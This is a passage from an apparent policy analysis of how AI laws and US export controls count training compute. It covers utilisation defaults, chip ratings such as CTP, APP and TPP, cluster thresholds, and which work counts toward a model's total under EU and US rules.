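The true count is 9 × 10²⁴ in every row. With a default utilisation of 30 per cent, the estimate for version C exceeds the EU threshold, while the estimate for version A is a third below it. With a default of 50 per cent, all three estimates exceed it.

A default therefore overstates the compute of inefficient developers, such as newcomers, companies with slow networks and those limited to export-grade or domestic chips. It also overstates the compute of developers who switch to shorter numbers without getting the full increase in speed, as in version B, because their peak doubles but their actual speed rises by less. It understates the compute of efficient developers. A company that reaches 60 per cent utilisation could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations and report only half of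 them under a 30 per cent default. Since the largest AI companies can afford the best engineers, a low default would favour the developers that thresholds are mainly meant to catch.

No single default for utilisation would keep every provider within the Commission's margin of error. A default of 30 per cent would do so only if actual utilisation was between 21 and 39 per cent, and a default of 50 per cent only if it was between 35 and 65 per cent. Utilisation normally ranges from 20 to 60 per cent, and a default would have to be below 29 per cent to cover runs at the bottom of that range and above 46 per cent to cover runs at the top.

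The case for a default is stronger when a developer has no measurements. The default should be high, perhaps 60 per cent, so that developers with lower utilisation have a reason to measure it. A low default would give efficient developers a reason to discard their records. A high one would burden small developers who lack the tools to measure utilisation, but most of them are far below the threshold and can show this more easily from their chip-hours. Even at its full 8-bit peak, an H100 needs about 1.4 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a developer who used fewer on that chip is below the threshold whatever its utilisation.

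Developers of larger models should be able to measure utilisation, because they need it to manage their costs. Epoch AI warns that profilers, software that counts a model's operations, can be very inaccurate and sometimes skip operations they don't recognise. For an ordinary language model, calculating utilisation from the number of tokens processed is safer. A reporting form would need to include average utilisation over the whole run, the number format used for the peak, and how attention and recomputation were treated. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether "40 per cent" means 9 × 10²⁴ operations or twice as many.

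## Rating unlike chips on one scale

A regulator does not need to know utilisation if it measures how much hardware a developer used rather than how many operations the hardware performed. A hardware-adjusted measure converts the hours on each kind of chip into hours on one reference chip, or multiplies those hours by an official rating. None of the AI laws described above sets its threshold this way. But the United States has rated unlike computers on a single scale since 1991 to decide which ones need an export licence, and it has had to change the formula more than once.

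*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), a handbook for exporters, lists four requirements for such a rating: it must be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit, and it must produce one number per computer. Utilisation depends on software, so the export ratings all start from peak speed.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

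From 1991 to 2006, exporters used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), stated in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The rating of a single arithmetic circuit was

**operations per second × (1/3 + *P*/96)**

where *P* is the number of bits. A 64-bit operation had a weight of 1, a 32-bit operation two-thirds and a 16-bit operation one-half. The exporter did the sum for every length the circuit could handle and took the highest result.

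Suppose a processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and has two circuits, one for addition and one for multiplication, that each complete one 64-bit operation per cycle. Each circuit scores 2,600 MTOPS. The rules counted the first in full and the second at 75 per cent, so the processor's rating was 4,550 MTOPS. If each circuit can also process 32-bit numbers two at a time, it scores 5,200 × 2/3, or about 3,470, and the processor's rating rises to about 6,070 even though its 64-bit speed is the same.

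CTP applied further discounts to larger machines. Where processors did not share memory, each additional one counted for between 75 and 30 per cent of its full value, depending on how many there were, and for less if the links between them were slow. CTP therefore partly accounted for networking, which later ratings mostly left out.

In the rule that replaced the formula, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau explained that cheap processors had gained circuits for short numbers, mainly to handle sound and video. CTP counted these circuits and so overstated the processors' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. It also made ordinary machines appear too similar to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and which mattered more for national security. CTP had also become difficult to calculate. According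 to the handbook, some calculations required confidential details of a computer's design, and experts disagreed about the answer even when they had those details.

The limits went out of date faster than the formula. In December 2000, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 28,000 MTOPS to countries of concern. By January 2002 the limit was 85,000, and the president announced that it would rise to 190,000, according to *Export Controls* (2002) by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress. An earlier report, also called *Export Controls*, found a more basic weakness, which was that a buyer could link many computers that were each below the limit and get more computing power than the controls allowed.

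### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), ignores every operation shorter than 64 bits:

**APP = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)**

Each processor's score is its speed multiplied by a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for everything else. An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 billion cycles per second, with two operations per cycle, reaches 0.0052 trillion operations per second and scores 0.00156. A processor in Cray's X1E vector supercomputer reaches 0.018 trillion operations per second and scores 0.0163. The Cray processor is about 3.5 times as fast as the Opteron, but its score is about ten times as high.

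The weights are in effect default utilisation figures. The Bureau based the 0.9 on the share of peak that vector machines reached in practice, and the 0.3 on a rough comparison of vector and non-vector machines. It admitted that efficiency varied widely among the machines with the lower weight. Like any default, the weights are therefore inaccurate for machines that differ from the assumed figure, but the Bureau accepted this so that exporters could calculate APP from public brochures.

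Mixed hardware is easy to add up under APP. For a Hewlett-Packard server with 32 processors of one kind and 32 of another, the Bureau of Industry and Security adds 0.0614 and 0.0422 to get about 0.104. The results are stranger for networked processors, because the score depends on the type of network. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 Opterons scores 6.39, more than eight times the export limit of 0.75, because Cray's own network connects them. A cluster with the same number of equally fast Opterons, in four-processor servers joined by Ethernet, scores 0.00624, the rating of one server.

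The Bureau did this deliberately, because China already had clusters of ordinary computers that were among the fastest in the world, and it saw little point in controlling systems that anyone could assemble. But the handbook treats InfiniBand the same way as Ethernet, and developers now use both to connect AI clusters. Under the 2006 method, a site with 100,000 AI chips on such a network would have the same rating as a single server.

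The government abandoned CTP but kept APP, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) more than a decade later. However, APP does not measure what matters for AI. A chip without 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it trains a model. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, while its newer B300 performs only a little over one trillion because NVIDIA used the chip space for shorter number formats. APP would rate the B300 at about one-fiftieth of the H100, although the B300's 16-bit peak is more than twice as high.

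### Total Processing Performance

For AI chips, the government needed a rating that gave credit for short numbers again. It began controlling them in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rating since then has been

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length**

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The speed excludes gains from sparsity, and a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication, regardless of the format of the running total. If formats give different scores, the highest is the chip's TPP. For NVIDIA's H200, Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* multiplies 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second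 by 16 to get a TPP of 15,832.

If the only limit were on TPP, buyers could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. The 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 mm², so its density is about 19. The strictest controls applied to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

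The chip in versions A and B of the example run shows how differently the measures treat short numbers. The table leaves out CTP's discounts for combining circuits and assumes the chip has no 64-bit arithmetic.

| Measure | Weight of an operation | Score at 16 bits | Score at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTP, in trillions | 1/3 + *P*/96 | 500 | 833 |
| APP | Zero below 64 bits | 0 | 0 |
| TPP | *P* | 16,000 | 16,000 |
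| Unweighted speed, in trillions | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. The chip rates 16,000 at both 16 and 8 bits because its speed doubles when the length halves. A reporting threshold for training counts operations without weighting them by bit length, so an hour at full speed adds 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 16 bits and 7.2 × 10¹⁸ at 8 bits. TPP describes what a chip could do before anyone has chosen a format, so it would be awkward if the rating changed with that choice. Training compute describes work already done or planned, in formats the developer knows.

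The symmetry depends on how engineers divide up a chip, and it fails for several current products:

| Bits | H100 speed, TFLOP/s | H100 score | B300 speed, TFLOP/s | B300 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 | 4,300 | About 1.3 | About 80 |
| 16 | 989 | 15,800 | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| 6 | None | None | 4,500 | 27,000 |
| 4 | None | None | 13,500 | 54,000 |

NVIDIA designed the B300 to be unusually fast at 4 bits, which gives it a highest score of 54,000. For a developer who trains in 16 bits, the chip scores 36,000. A measure based on total processing performance (TPP), which uses the highest score, would overstate that developer's usable capacity by 50%.

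The A100, an older chip, has a less obvious version of the problem. It performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many with 8-bit *integers*, so it scores 4,992 either way. But it has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point (FP8) numbers, so a developer following an FP8 recipe gets at most the 16-bit speed.

### A threshold for clusters

The US reporting proposal of 2024, which never became final, would have covered hardware as well as training runs. As published in the Federal Register, it would have required a company to notify the government if it acquired or planned a computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". A cluster would have counted only if its machines were connected, directly or through one another, by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

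The proposal names no number format. This table shows how many chips it takes to reach 10²⁰:

| Chip | Counted at 16 bits | Counted at 8 bits | Counted at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example chip, versions A and B | 100,000 | 50,000 | Not available |
| NVIDIA B300 | 44,000 | 22,000 | 7,400 |

The proposal's wording supports two readings. It describes the speed as a "theoretical maximum", which suggests the fastest format a chip has, but "for AI training" suggests only the formats in which developers can train. In September 2024, an owner could reasonably have said that the second reading meant 16 bits. DeepSeek published its 8-bit method three months later, and NVIDIA has since trained large models in 4 bits. Under the second reading, the number of B300s that triggers the duty would therefore have dropped to a sixth of its earlier level without any change to the rule. A bit-weighted training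 threshold, by contrast, loosens as formats get shorter.

Stating the limit in TPP would have removed most of the ambiguity. A limit of 1.6 billion TPP would equal 100,000 of the example chips in either format, or about 30,000 B300s by their highest score. That is still a compromise for the B300, but everyone would calculate the same number. Weighting by bits makes more sense here than in a training count because the duty concerns what the owner could do with the hardware.

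The network condition is easier to avoid. An owner who linked the machines at 250 gigabits per second would have had nothing to report, whatever the size of the site. An owner who split 100,000 chips between two separate networks would have had two smaller clusters. Slow links make training less efficient, but this loss shrinks as developers learn to train with less communication.

Cluster speed is also a loose guide to what the owner trains. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second could complete the example run in under three days and reach 10²⁶ operations in 29. A cluster half that size would need 58 days to reach 10²⁶, which would not stop a serious developer. Officials could have used the threshold to find the largest machines, but they would have had to rely on the separate duty to report training runs for everything else.

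Proposals for international AI agreements set much lower limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several of them. One would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, while others would require licences from 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations per second and forbid clusters above 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰. H100 owners can apply a limit stated in H100s without having to settle which number format to use, but owners of other chips need a way to convert their hardware into H100 equivalents.

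### H100-equivalents and national totals

An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same performance as one H100. To convert another chip, an analyst divides its peak performance by the H100's. The unit has become popular because it turns a mixture of products into one number people can picture. But it has no agreed definition, and for recent chips the result depends heavily on which peak figures the analyst uses.

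One B300 is 2.3 H100-equivalents if both chips use 16-bit formats, 3.4 if the analyst divides the B300's TPP by the H100's, and 6.8 if each chip uses its fastest format, since the H100 has no format below 8 bits. A site with 10,000 B300s could therefore count as 23,000, 34,000 or 68,000 H100-equivalents. A law that used the unit would have to specify the format and publish a table of chip ratings.

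A site's total in H100-equivalents is also an unreliable guide to its physical size. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10,000 H100-equivalents to mean a site drawing about 10 megawatts. That is right for H100s, but under the conversion most favorable to the B300, fewer than 1,500 B300s would reach the same total, and they would draw much less power.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China, or between 5 and 6 per cent. That share does not measure China's capacity, because chips differ in speed. For example, 1.12 million H100s would have 2.8 times the 16-bit peak of the same number of Huawei chips rated at 353 trillion operations per second each.

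China states its national computing capacity in exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ operations per second). Figures for total capacity commonly refer to 32-bit arithmetic, and those for "intelligent computing" (AI hardware) to 16-bit. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second but only 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit ones, so one exaFLOP/s equals about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit and 15,000 at 32-bit. In 2023 the government set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP/s by 2025, which could mean 300,000 H100s or 4.5 million. Neither conversion is accurate, because the total includes ordinary servers that nobody would use to train a large model.

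The United States has also tried to manage capacity by country. Under its abandoned export rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have reviewed licence applications partly on the quantity of computing power. Most countries would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Because TPP has a fixed definition, exporters and officials could at least have agreed on how much of an allowance was left.

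### The example run in reference chip-hours

To turn a rating into a measure of training, multiply it by time:

**reference chip-hours = chip-hours × chip's rating ÷ reference chip's rating**

The chip from versions A and B is the reference. Version C's chip is rated 0.4 because its 16-bit peak is 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,000 trillion for the reference chip. The last column assumes that an hour on the reference chip costs $2 and that slower chips cost proportionally less per hour.

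| Version | Chip-hours | Rating | Reference chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 16-bit on fast chips | 6.25 million | 1 | 6.25 million | $12.5 million |
| B, 8-bit on fast chips | 4.17 million | 1 | 4.17 million | $8.3 million |
| C, 16-bit on slow chips | 25 million | 0.4 | 10 million | $20 million |

The adjustment corrects for the difference in hardware. Version C uses six times as many plain chip-hours as version B, but only 2.4 times as many after adjusting for its slower chips. The remaining gap comes from how well each developer used its chips.

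One advantage of this measure is that a cloud provider could calculate it from only the number of chips, the hours and a published rating, without knowing anything about the model. Exporters already do half of the calculation, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires them to state the total TPP of the AI chips in each licence application. The measure also tracks cost fairly well.

Rules aimed at data centres may need a way to rate unlike chips on one scale. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator renting out several kinds of chip knows how many it has supplied and for how long, but usually not how many operations its customers performed.

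The measure is much weaker as a trigger for a developer's safety duties, because all three versions produce a model of the same size from the same text. Suppose a regulator replaced the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations with 6.9 million reference chip-hours, the amount 10²⁵ operations would take at version A's efficiency. Version C would be 44 per cent over the limit with a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer training as in version B could use up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations before the duties applied, while one training as in version C would reach the limit at 6.3 × 10²⁴.

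The measure also counts time when no training happens. If a fault left version A's 10,000 chips idle for a day, the total would rise by 240,000 chip-hours, or nearly 4 per cent, without improving the model. A regulator could exclude idle time, but would then have to audit the developer's logs, which the measure was chosen to avoid.

The errors in this measure are not random, which weakens the defence that a rough measure only has to find the large projects. Skilled developers with the newest chips train the most capable models per reference chip-hour, and they are also the most likely to build something dangerous. A raw count has its own difficulties with utilisation, but it does not rate a project as more dangerous for being wasteful.

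### Memory and networks

A chip's usefulness depends on more than its peak arithmetic speed. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 can read its memory at 4.8 terabytes per second and the H100 at about 3.4. The H800 also has the same TPP as the H100, although its links to other chips are much slower. The same engineers can therefore get more useful work from a reference chip-hour on some chips than on others.

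One remedy is to add memory and network speed to the formula. Officials considered such formulas before 2006, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that the alternatives to CTP raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data. The data are easier to get today because chip makers advertise memory speed, but the right weights are still hard to choose because they depend on the task. For example, fast memory helps a trained model generate text more than it helps the large matrix multiplications of training.

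The Bureau of Industry and Security has lately used separate limits instead of a combined score. Its January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of applications to sell certain chips to China if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Separate limits need no weights, but they only show whether each chip falls below them. This works for licensing but doesn't help add up the compute of a training run that used two kinds of chip.

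### Chips designed around the rating

Export controls have changed the chips that manufacturers make. The October 2022 controls applied to a fast chip only if its links could also carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA avoided them by slowing the links on the H800, which DeepSeek later used.

In 2023 the Bureau removed the condition on links and relied on TPP and density. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. Its density is 2.9, and a lower limit of 1,600 applied to chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which made it attractive for running finished models. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a licence anyway, and extended the requirement to chips that matched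 its memory or link speed.

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it exceeded both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid control by reducing whichever specification it could more easily sacrifice. The 2026 rule gives easier treatment only to chips below both limits, so a chip that is low on one measure but too high on the other does not qualify.

Officials probably chose some limits to fit particular chips more than to reflect a judgement about how much computing power is dangerous. By Introl's figures, AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, within 1 per cent of the 21,000 limit, and the Bureau names that chip and the H200 as examples of what the rule covers. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, a 25 per cent US import tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory speed in a set range. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is near the middle of that band.

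A training threshold based on ratings would give developers a similar reason to look for chips that outperform their ratings. Suppose the official scale used 16-bit speed and a developer trained the example run in 4 bits on B300s, at an assumed 20 per cent of their 4-bit peak. The run would take about 930,000 chip-hours, which would count as 2.1 million reference chip-hours, a third of version A's total. Rating the B300 by its TPP would raise the count to 3.1 million, which is still only half of version A's total.

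Manufacturers also have some control over the ratings, which are based on the speeds they claim in their brochures. Relying on these claims has been a useful safeguard for most products, since a company that understates its chip's speed loses sales. It is less reliable when the customer wants a low official figure. The 2006 handbook also covered computers that a manufacturer could speed up later for a fee. It called for rating them as shipped and recalculating after the upgrade. If a developer could unlock its chips in the middle of a training run, someone would have to record the date, because the hours before and after the change would need different ratings.

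## Which computation belongs to a model

The example run's 9 × 10²⁴ operations cover only the training of a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A real developer would do much more computing. It might test ideas on small models, use another model to write some of the training text, and later train the finished model further to follow instructions or solve problems. A rule that counts all of this can give a total more than ten times as high as one that counts only the main run. Number formats and utilisation rarely make that much difference.

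### What the European Commission counts

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ applies to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111 of the AI Act explains that this covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission derives a general rule from this: providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It decided against a complete list of activities because training methods change too quickly.

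Anything that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. The Commission also treats whatever the provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's life, even after release, so a series of updates can carry a model over the threshold. (For the lower threshold of 10²³, only the compute behind parameter updates counts.)

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. If it isn't public, the provider counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for samples it threw away. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the forward passes for all 100, because it needed all of them to select the best.

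Discarded samples can add a lot to a training run's compute total. Suppose a second model with 100 billion parameters wrote some of the text for the example run. At two operations per parameter, it uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The example run is 10²⁴ operations below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, so the second model can generate 5 trillion tokens before the total reaches the threshold. If the developer keeps all of them, they can make up a third of the training text. If it keeps one in ten, they can make up only about 3 per cent, or 500 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25 per cent of the model's pretraining compute, which is unusually high. The same share would bring the example run to 1.13 × 10²⁵.

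Providers must also include the compute used to produce any existing weights they build on, whether they average several models into one or start training from an older model, because the new model benefits from that earlier training.

### What the Commission leaves out

The computation used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count, because a provider may be unable to tell that data from other public data. Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) don't count, since they measure a model without improving it. Counting them would also give developers near the threshold a reason to test less.

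A model's compute total excludes failed experiments and exploratory research because they contribute to the model only through what people learn from them. If they counted, every new model's total would include the compute its company used for past research.

The Commission does not explain why it excludes recomputation. The Frontier Model Forum's reason for excluding it is that the extra operations save memory but do not make the model more capable.

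The remaining exclusions are more controversial. Providers may leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the training of the "teacher" in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns from a larger model's outputs. Here too the Commission gives no reason, though Erben and colleagues describe a practical difficulty. Nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of an auxiliary model's training carries over to the model it helps. Often only the company that made the auxiliary model knows how much compute its training used. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, draws on 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute.

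Only the teacher's *training* drops out. Running the teacher contributes to the student's capabilities, so under the general rule those forward passes should count.

### Narrower and wider lists

The Frontier Model Forum's shorter list leaves out recomputation and all discarded versions of a model, and does not mention synthetic data or teacher models. If a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, the Forum counts all the compute toward the resulting model. Models that only work side by side, like a chatbot and its safety filter, each have their own total. The Forum also wants developers to report only the best variant of each foundation model in a given period, such as six months.

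Erben and colleagues offer a test instead of a list. Under this test, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, shows why the test covers more than parameter updates. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on that move took 10¹¹. Counting only the training would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. The test includes the searches because they depended on the program's current skill.

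Ordinary synthetic text fails the test because any developer could reuse it. The study therefore recommends not counting the compute used to generate it, though it acknowledges that recital 111 suggests the opposite. It argues that, in fairness, a company that generates its own synthetic data shouldn't report more compute than one that buys the same data. The Commission's rule avoids this problem only if the buyer counts the seller's forward passes, and the buyer may have to guess how many there were.

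Under the study's proposal, developers could also skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This allowance is generous for a run near a threshold. If the 9 × 10²⁴ operations of the example run were only 80 per cent of the total, the full figure would be 1.13 × 10²⁵.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a much broader count that includes all the computation a developer uses to produce the final system. This covers teacher models, data curation, discarded versions, recomputation, and even multiplications by zero that the hardware carries out. Casper and colleagues worry that any narrower definition would encourage developers to move work outside it.

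The case for counting discarded versions is persuasive. Training five models and releasing the best improves the result in much the same way as keeping the best 10 of 100 samples. The Forum excludes the four unused models, and the Commission's exemption for lessons learnt by people doesn't obviously cover them. The case for counting recomputation is weaker, because counting it would penalise developers who are short of memory.

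Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the compute used to produce open resources that they obtain for free, since everyone else can use those resources too. Developers could also leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if they can justify this to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against a safety exemption because safety training often makes a model more capable as well. Safety fine-tuning usually takes a small share of the total compute, so exempting it would seldom change the outcome and might not justify the disputes it would cause.

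### A student and its teacher

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and had earlier trained its teacher with 5 × 10²⁵. The student has 50 billion parameters, the teacher has 500 billion, and each learned from about 16.7 trillion tokens. The teacher wrote a fifth of the student's text, or 3.33 trillion tokens, and the developer has published neither the text nor the teacher. Writing the text took

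**2 × (500 × 10⁹) × (3.33 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

The table gives the student's total under each approach. It includes ECCN 4E091, the defunct export control from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

| Approach | Added to the student's own training | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Erben and colleagues | Nothing, because the text is reusable | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
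| European Commission | Writing the text | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| BIS, in ECCN 4E091 | Writing the text and training the teacher | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Casper and colleagues | Writing the text and training the teacher | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |

The highest total is almost twelve times the lowest. The Commission's figure is below the EU threshold, but it would have been above it if the developer had discarded half of the teacher model's output. Generating the output would then have taken 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to 1.17 × 10²⁵.

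Distillation can also work without new text. The teacher reads the student's training text and supplies probabilities for each next word, which the student learns to match. If the teacher did this for all 16.7 trillion tokens, its forward passes would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the student's training. Erben and colleagues would count these operations, because such outputs belong to one training process. So a large teacher can put a student over the threshold even when the teacher's own training is exempt.

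Casper and colleagues call the omission of a teacher model's compute the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the company's reasoning model R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out R1's training. They also report that an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines counted the compute used to train teacher models, but the final version does not.

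The exclusion does less harm if the teacher is itself regulated. At 5 × 10²⁵ operations, this one is well above the EU threshold, and a developer that sells access to it must notify the Commission anyway. The rules are less clear for a teacher that is used only inside the company. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to others. That might cover a teacher, but nobody has settled the point. If it doesn't, the developer's most capable model and its student could both fall outside the rules.

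### When another company modifies a model

The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a share instead of a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

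For the example run, a third is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. Few modifications use nearly that much compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent of the pretraining compute.

Smaller modifications can still have large effects. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 10 to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition, using about a fifth of the base model's training compute. If another company had done this work, its compute would have been below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still point to the change in capabilities, since the threshold is only indicative.

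If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the fallback mark is a third of 10²⁵ for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The example run is below the systemic-risk threshold, so its fallback is 3.3 × 10²². This is about ninety times lower than the true mark, which gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the original compute figure.

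The one-third test also lets a model exceed 10²⁵ operations without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose a second company adds 2 × 10²⁴ operations to the model from the example run. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but neither company has to notify, because the original provider stayed below 10²⁵ and the modifier stayed below a third of the original model's compute. The original provider would have had to notify if it had done the extra training itself or paid the second company to do it. This gap affects original models trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. The range could widen if several companies modify a model in turn, because the guidelines don't specify whether to add their contributions together.

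The American test served a different purpose. ECCN 4E091 did not control open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, it did control a closed model built on one after enough additional training. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of a reference amount, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, apparently a slip.)

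Under the regulation, that reference amount is the compute *needed* to match the best published model with the most efficient published methods, not the training compute of the model being modified. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes it slightly differently, as the compute used for the most advanced open-weight model. If the reference amount were 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a developer could use up to 10²⁶ operations to modify any open model without a licence.

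If someone published the model from the example run and another company added 2 × 10²⁵ operations to it, that company would become a new provider under the EU's test, because the addition is more than double the original computation. Under the American test, the addition would have been too small to matter. BIS wanted to protect closed models that were clearly better than anything the public could download, while the Commission wanted to determine who should be responsible for a changed model.

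### Work spread over chips, companies and countries

A developer that uses different chips can easily get a raw count by adding up the totals for each kind. Counting is harder when the computation runs on hardware the developer doesn't control. A company that buys text from another firm's closed model knows how many tokens it received, but not how large the model is or how many drafts the other firm discarded. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasoned estimate based on the price paid and the market value of compute.

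Companies can also share the work. Under the EU rules, training that a contractor does on the provider's behalf counts toward the provider's total. When a consortium has a model developed, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but sometimes the consortium itself. Casper and colleagues define a "developer" to include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that partners cannot each report only a fraction of the computation, though an informal arrangement would be harder to catch.

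A provider that offers a model in the EU includes operations in its compute count regardless of where they were performed. If the original developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product there, that company becomes the provider and needs a compute figure for training it had no part in.

The American rule depended on the chips used. BIS claimed authority over weights trained abroad if the chips were subject to its advanced-computing controls, and later fine-tuning on other hardware did not remove that authority. Suppose two foreign developers enlarged versions A and C of the example run to 10²⁶ operations each, and only version C's chips fell outside US jurisdiction. Only version A's weights would need an American licence, even though the raw counts would be equal.

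### Drafting that narrows the gaps

Some boundaries give technically similar projects very different totals. Developers commonly make a smaller version of a large model either by training a student on its outputs or by cutting away part of the large model and training what remains. With the figures above, the Commission's total is 8.3 × 10²⁴ for the student and about 5.5 × 10²⁵ for the cut-down model. The second total is higher because it includes the compute used to train the large model's weights.

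ECCN 4E091 also produced a sudden jump, because it counted a closed teacher's training only if more than 10 per cent of the student's training operations involved that teacher's unpublished data. The student in the example would have 5 × 10²⁴ operations at 9 per cent and 5.7 × 10²⁵ at 11 per cent. Adding the teacher's training operations in proportion to the teacher's share of the data would remove the jump. This would be an arbitrary measure of what the student learned, but no more arbitrary than counting all or none of the teacher's training.

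BIS anticipated some ways of splitting the total. It treated checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of a model as one data source, so a developer could not have stayed below the 10 per cent threshold by dividing the work among them. It also ruled that no training operation should count twice, which matters when a teacher model and a student model share an ancestor. If several closed models passed the threshold, only the one with the most training compute counted.

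Exemptions for public material need a time limit. Otherwise the computation used to train a developer's own half-finished model would stop counting as soon as the developer published it. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer itself released within, say, six months before the new project began.

A general anti-avoidance clause, like those in tax law, would let a regulator disregard steps taken mainly to lower the total. It would help in blatant cases, but most of these techniques have ordinary engineering uses. Companies distil models because small models are cheaper to run, and it would be hard to prove another motive. The Commission's general rule about contributions to capability doesn't depend on motive, but it can't easily override a specific exclusion such as the one for teacher models.

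Adding up compute across affiliates is more straightforward. When BIS decided which companies could receive model weights without a licence, it considered where their ultimate parent was headquartered, so a subsidiary in a trusted country did not qualify if its parent was based outside the trusted countries. A reporting rule could also look to the ultimate parent, and combine the compute that its subsidiaries use on one model.

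Documentation makes all of these rules easier to apply. The Commission expects providers below the threshold to monitor their compute throughout a model's life. It expects those above the threshold to report a total to two significant figures and describe their method. Casper and colleagues want an itemised report, with a calculation and a justification for each activity left out. An official could then recalculate the total under a different rule, which they couldn't do from a single figure.

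They also propose a separate cost threshold, since human-written data costs money but uses no compute, while the reverse is true of machine-written data. Exceeding either threshold would trigger the duties. New York's original bill covered only models that exceeded both, which narrowed the law instead of closing gaps in it.

### Whether the total still tracks capability

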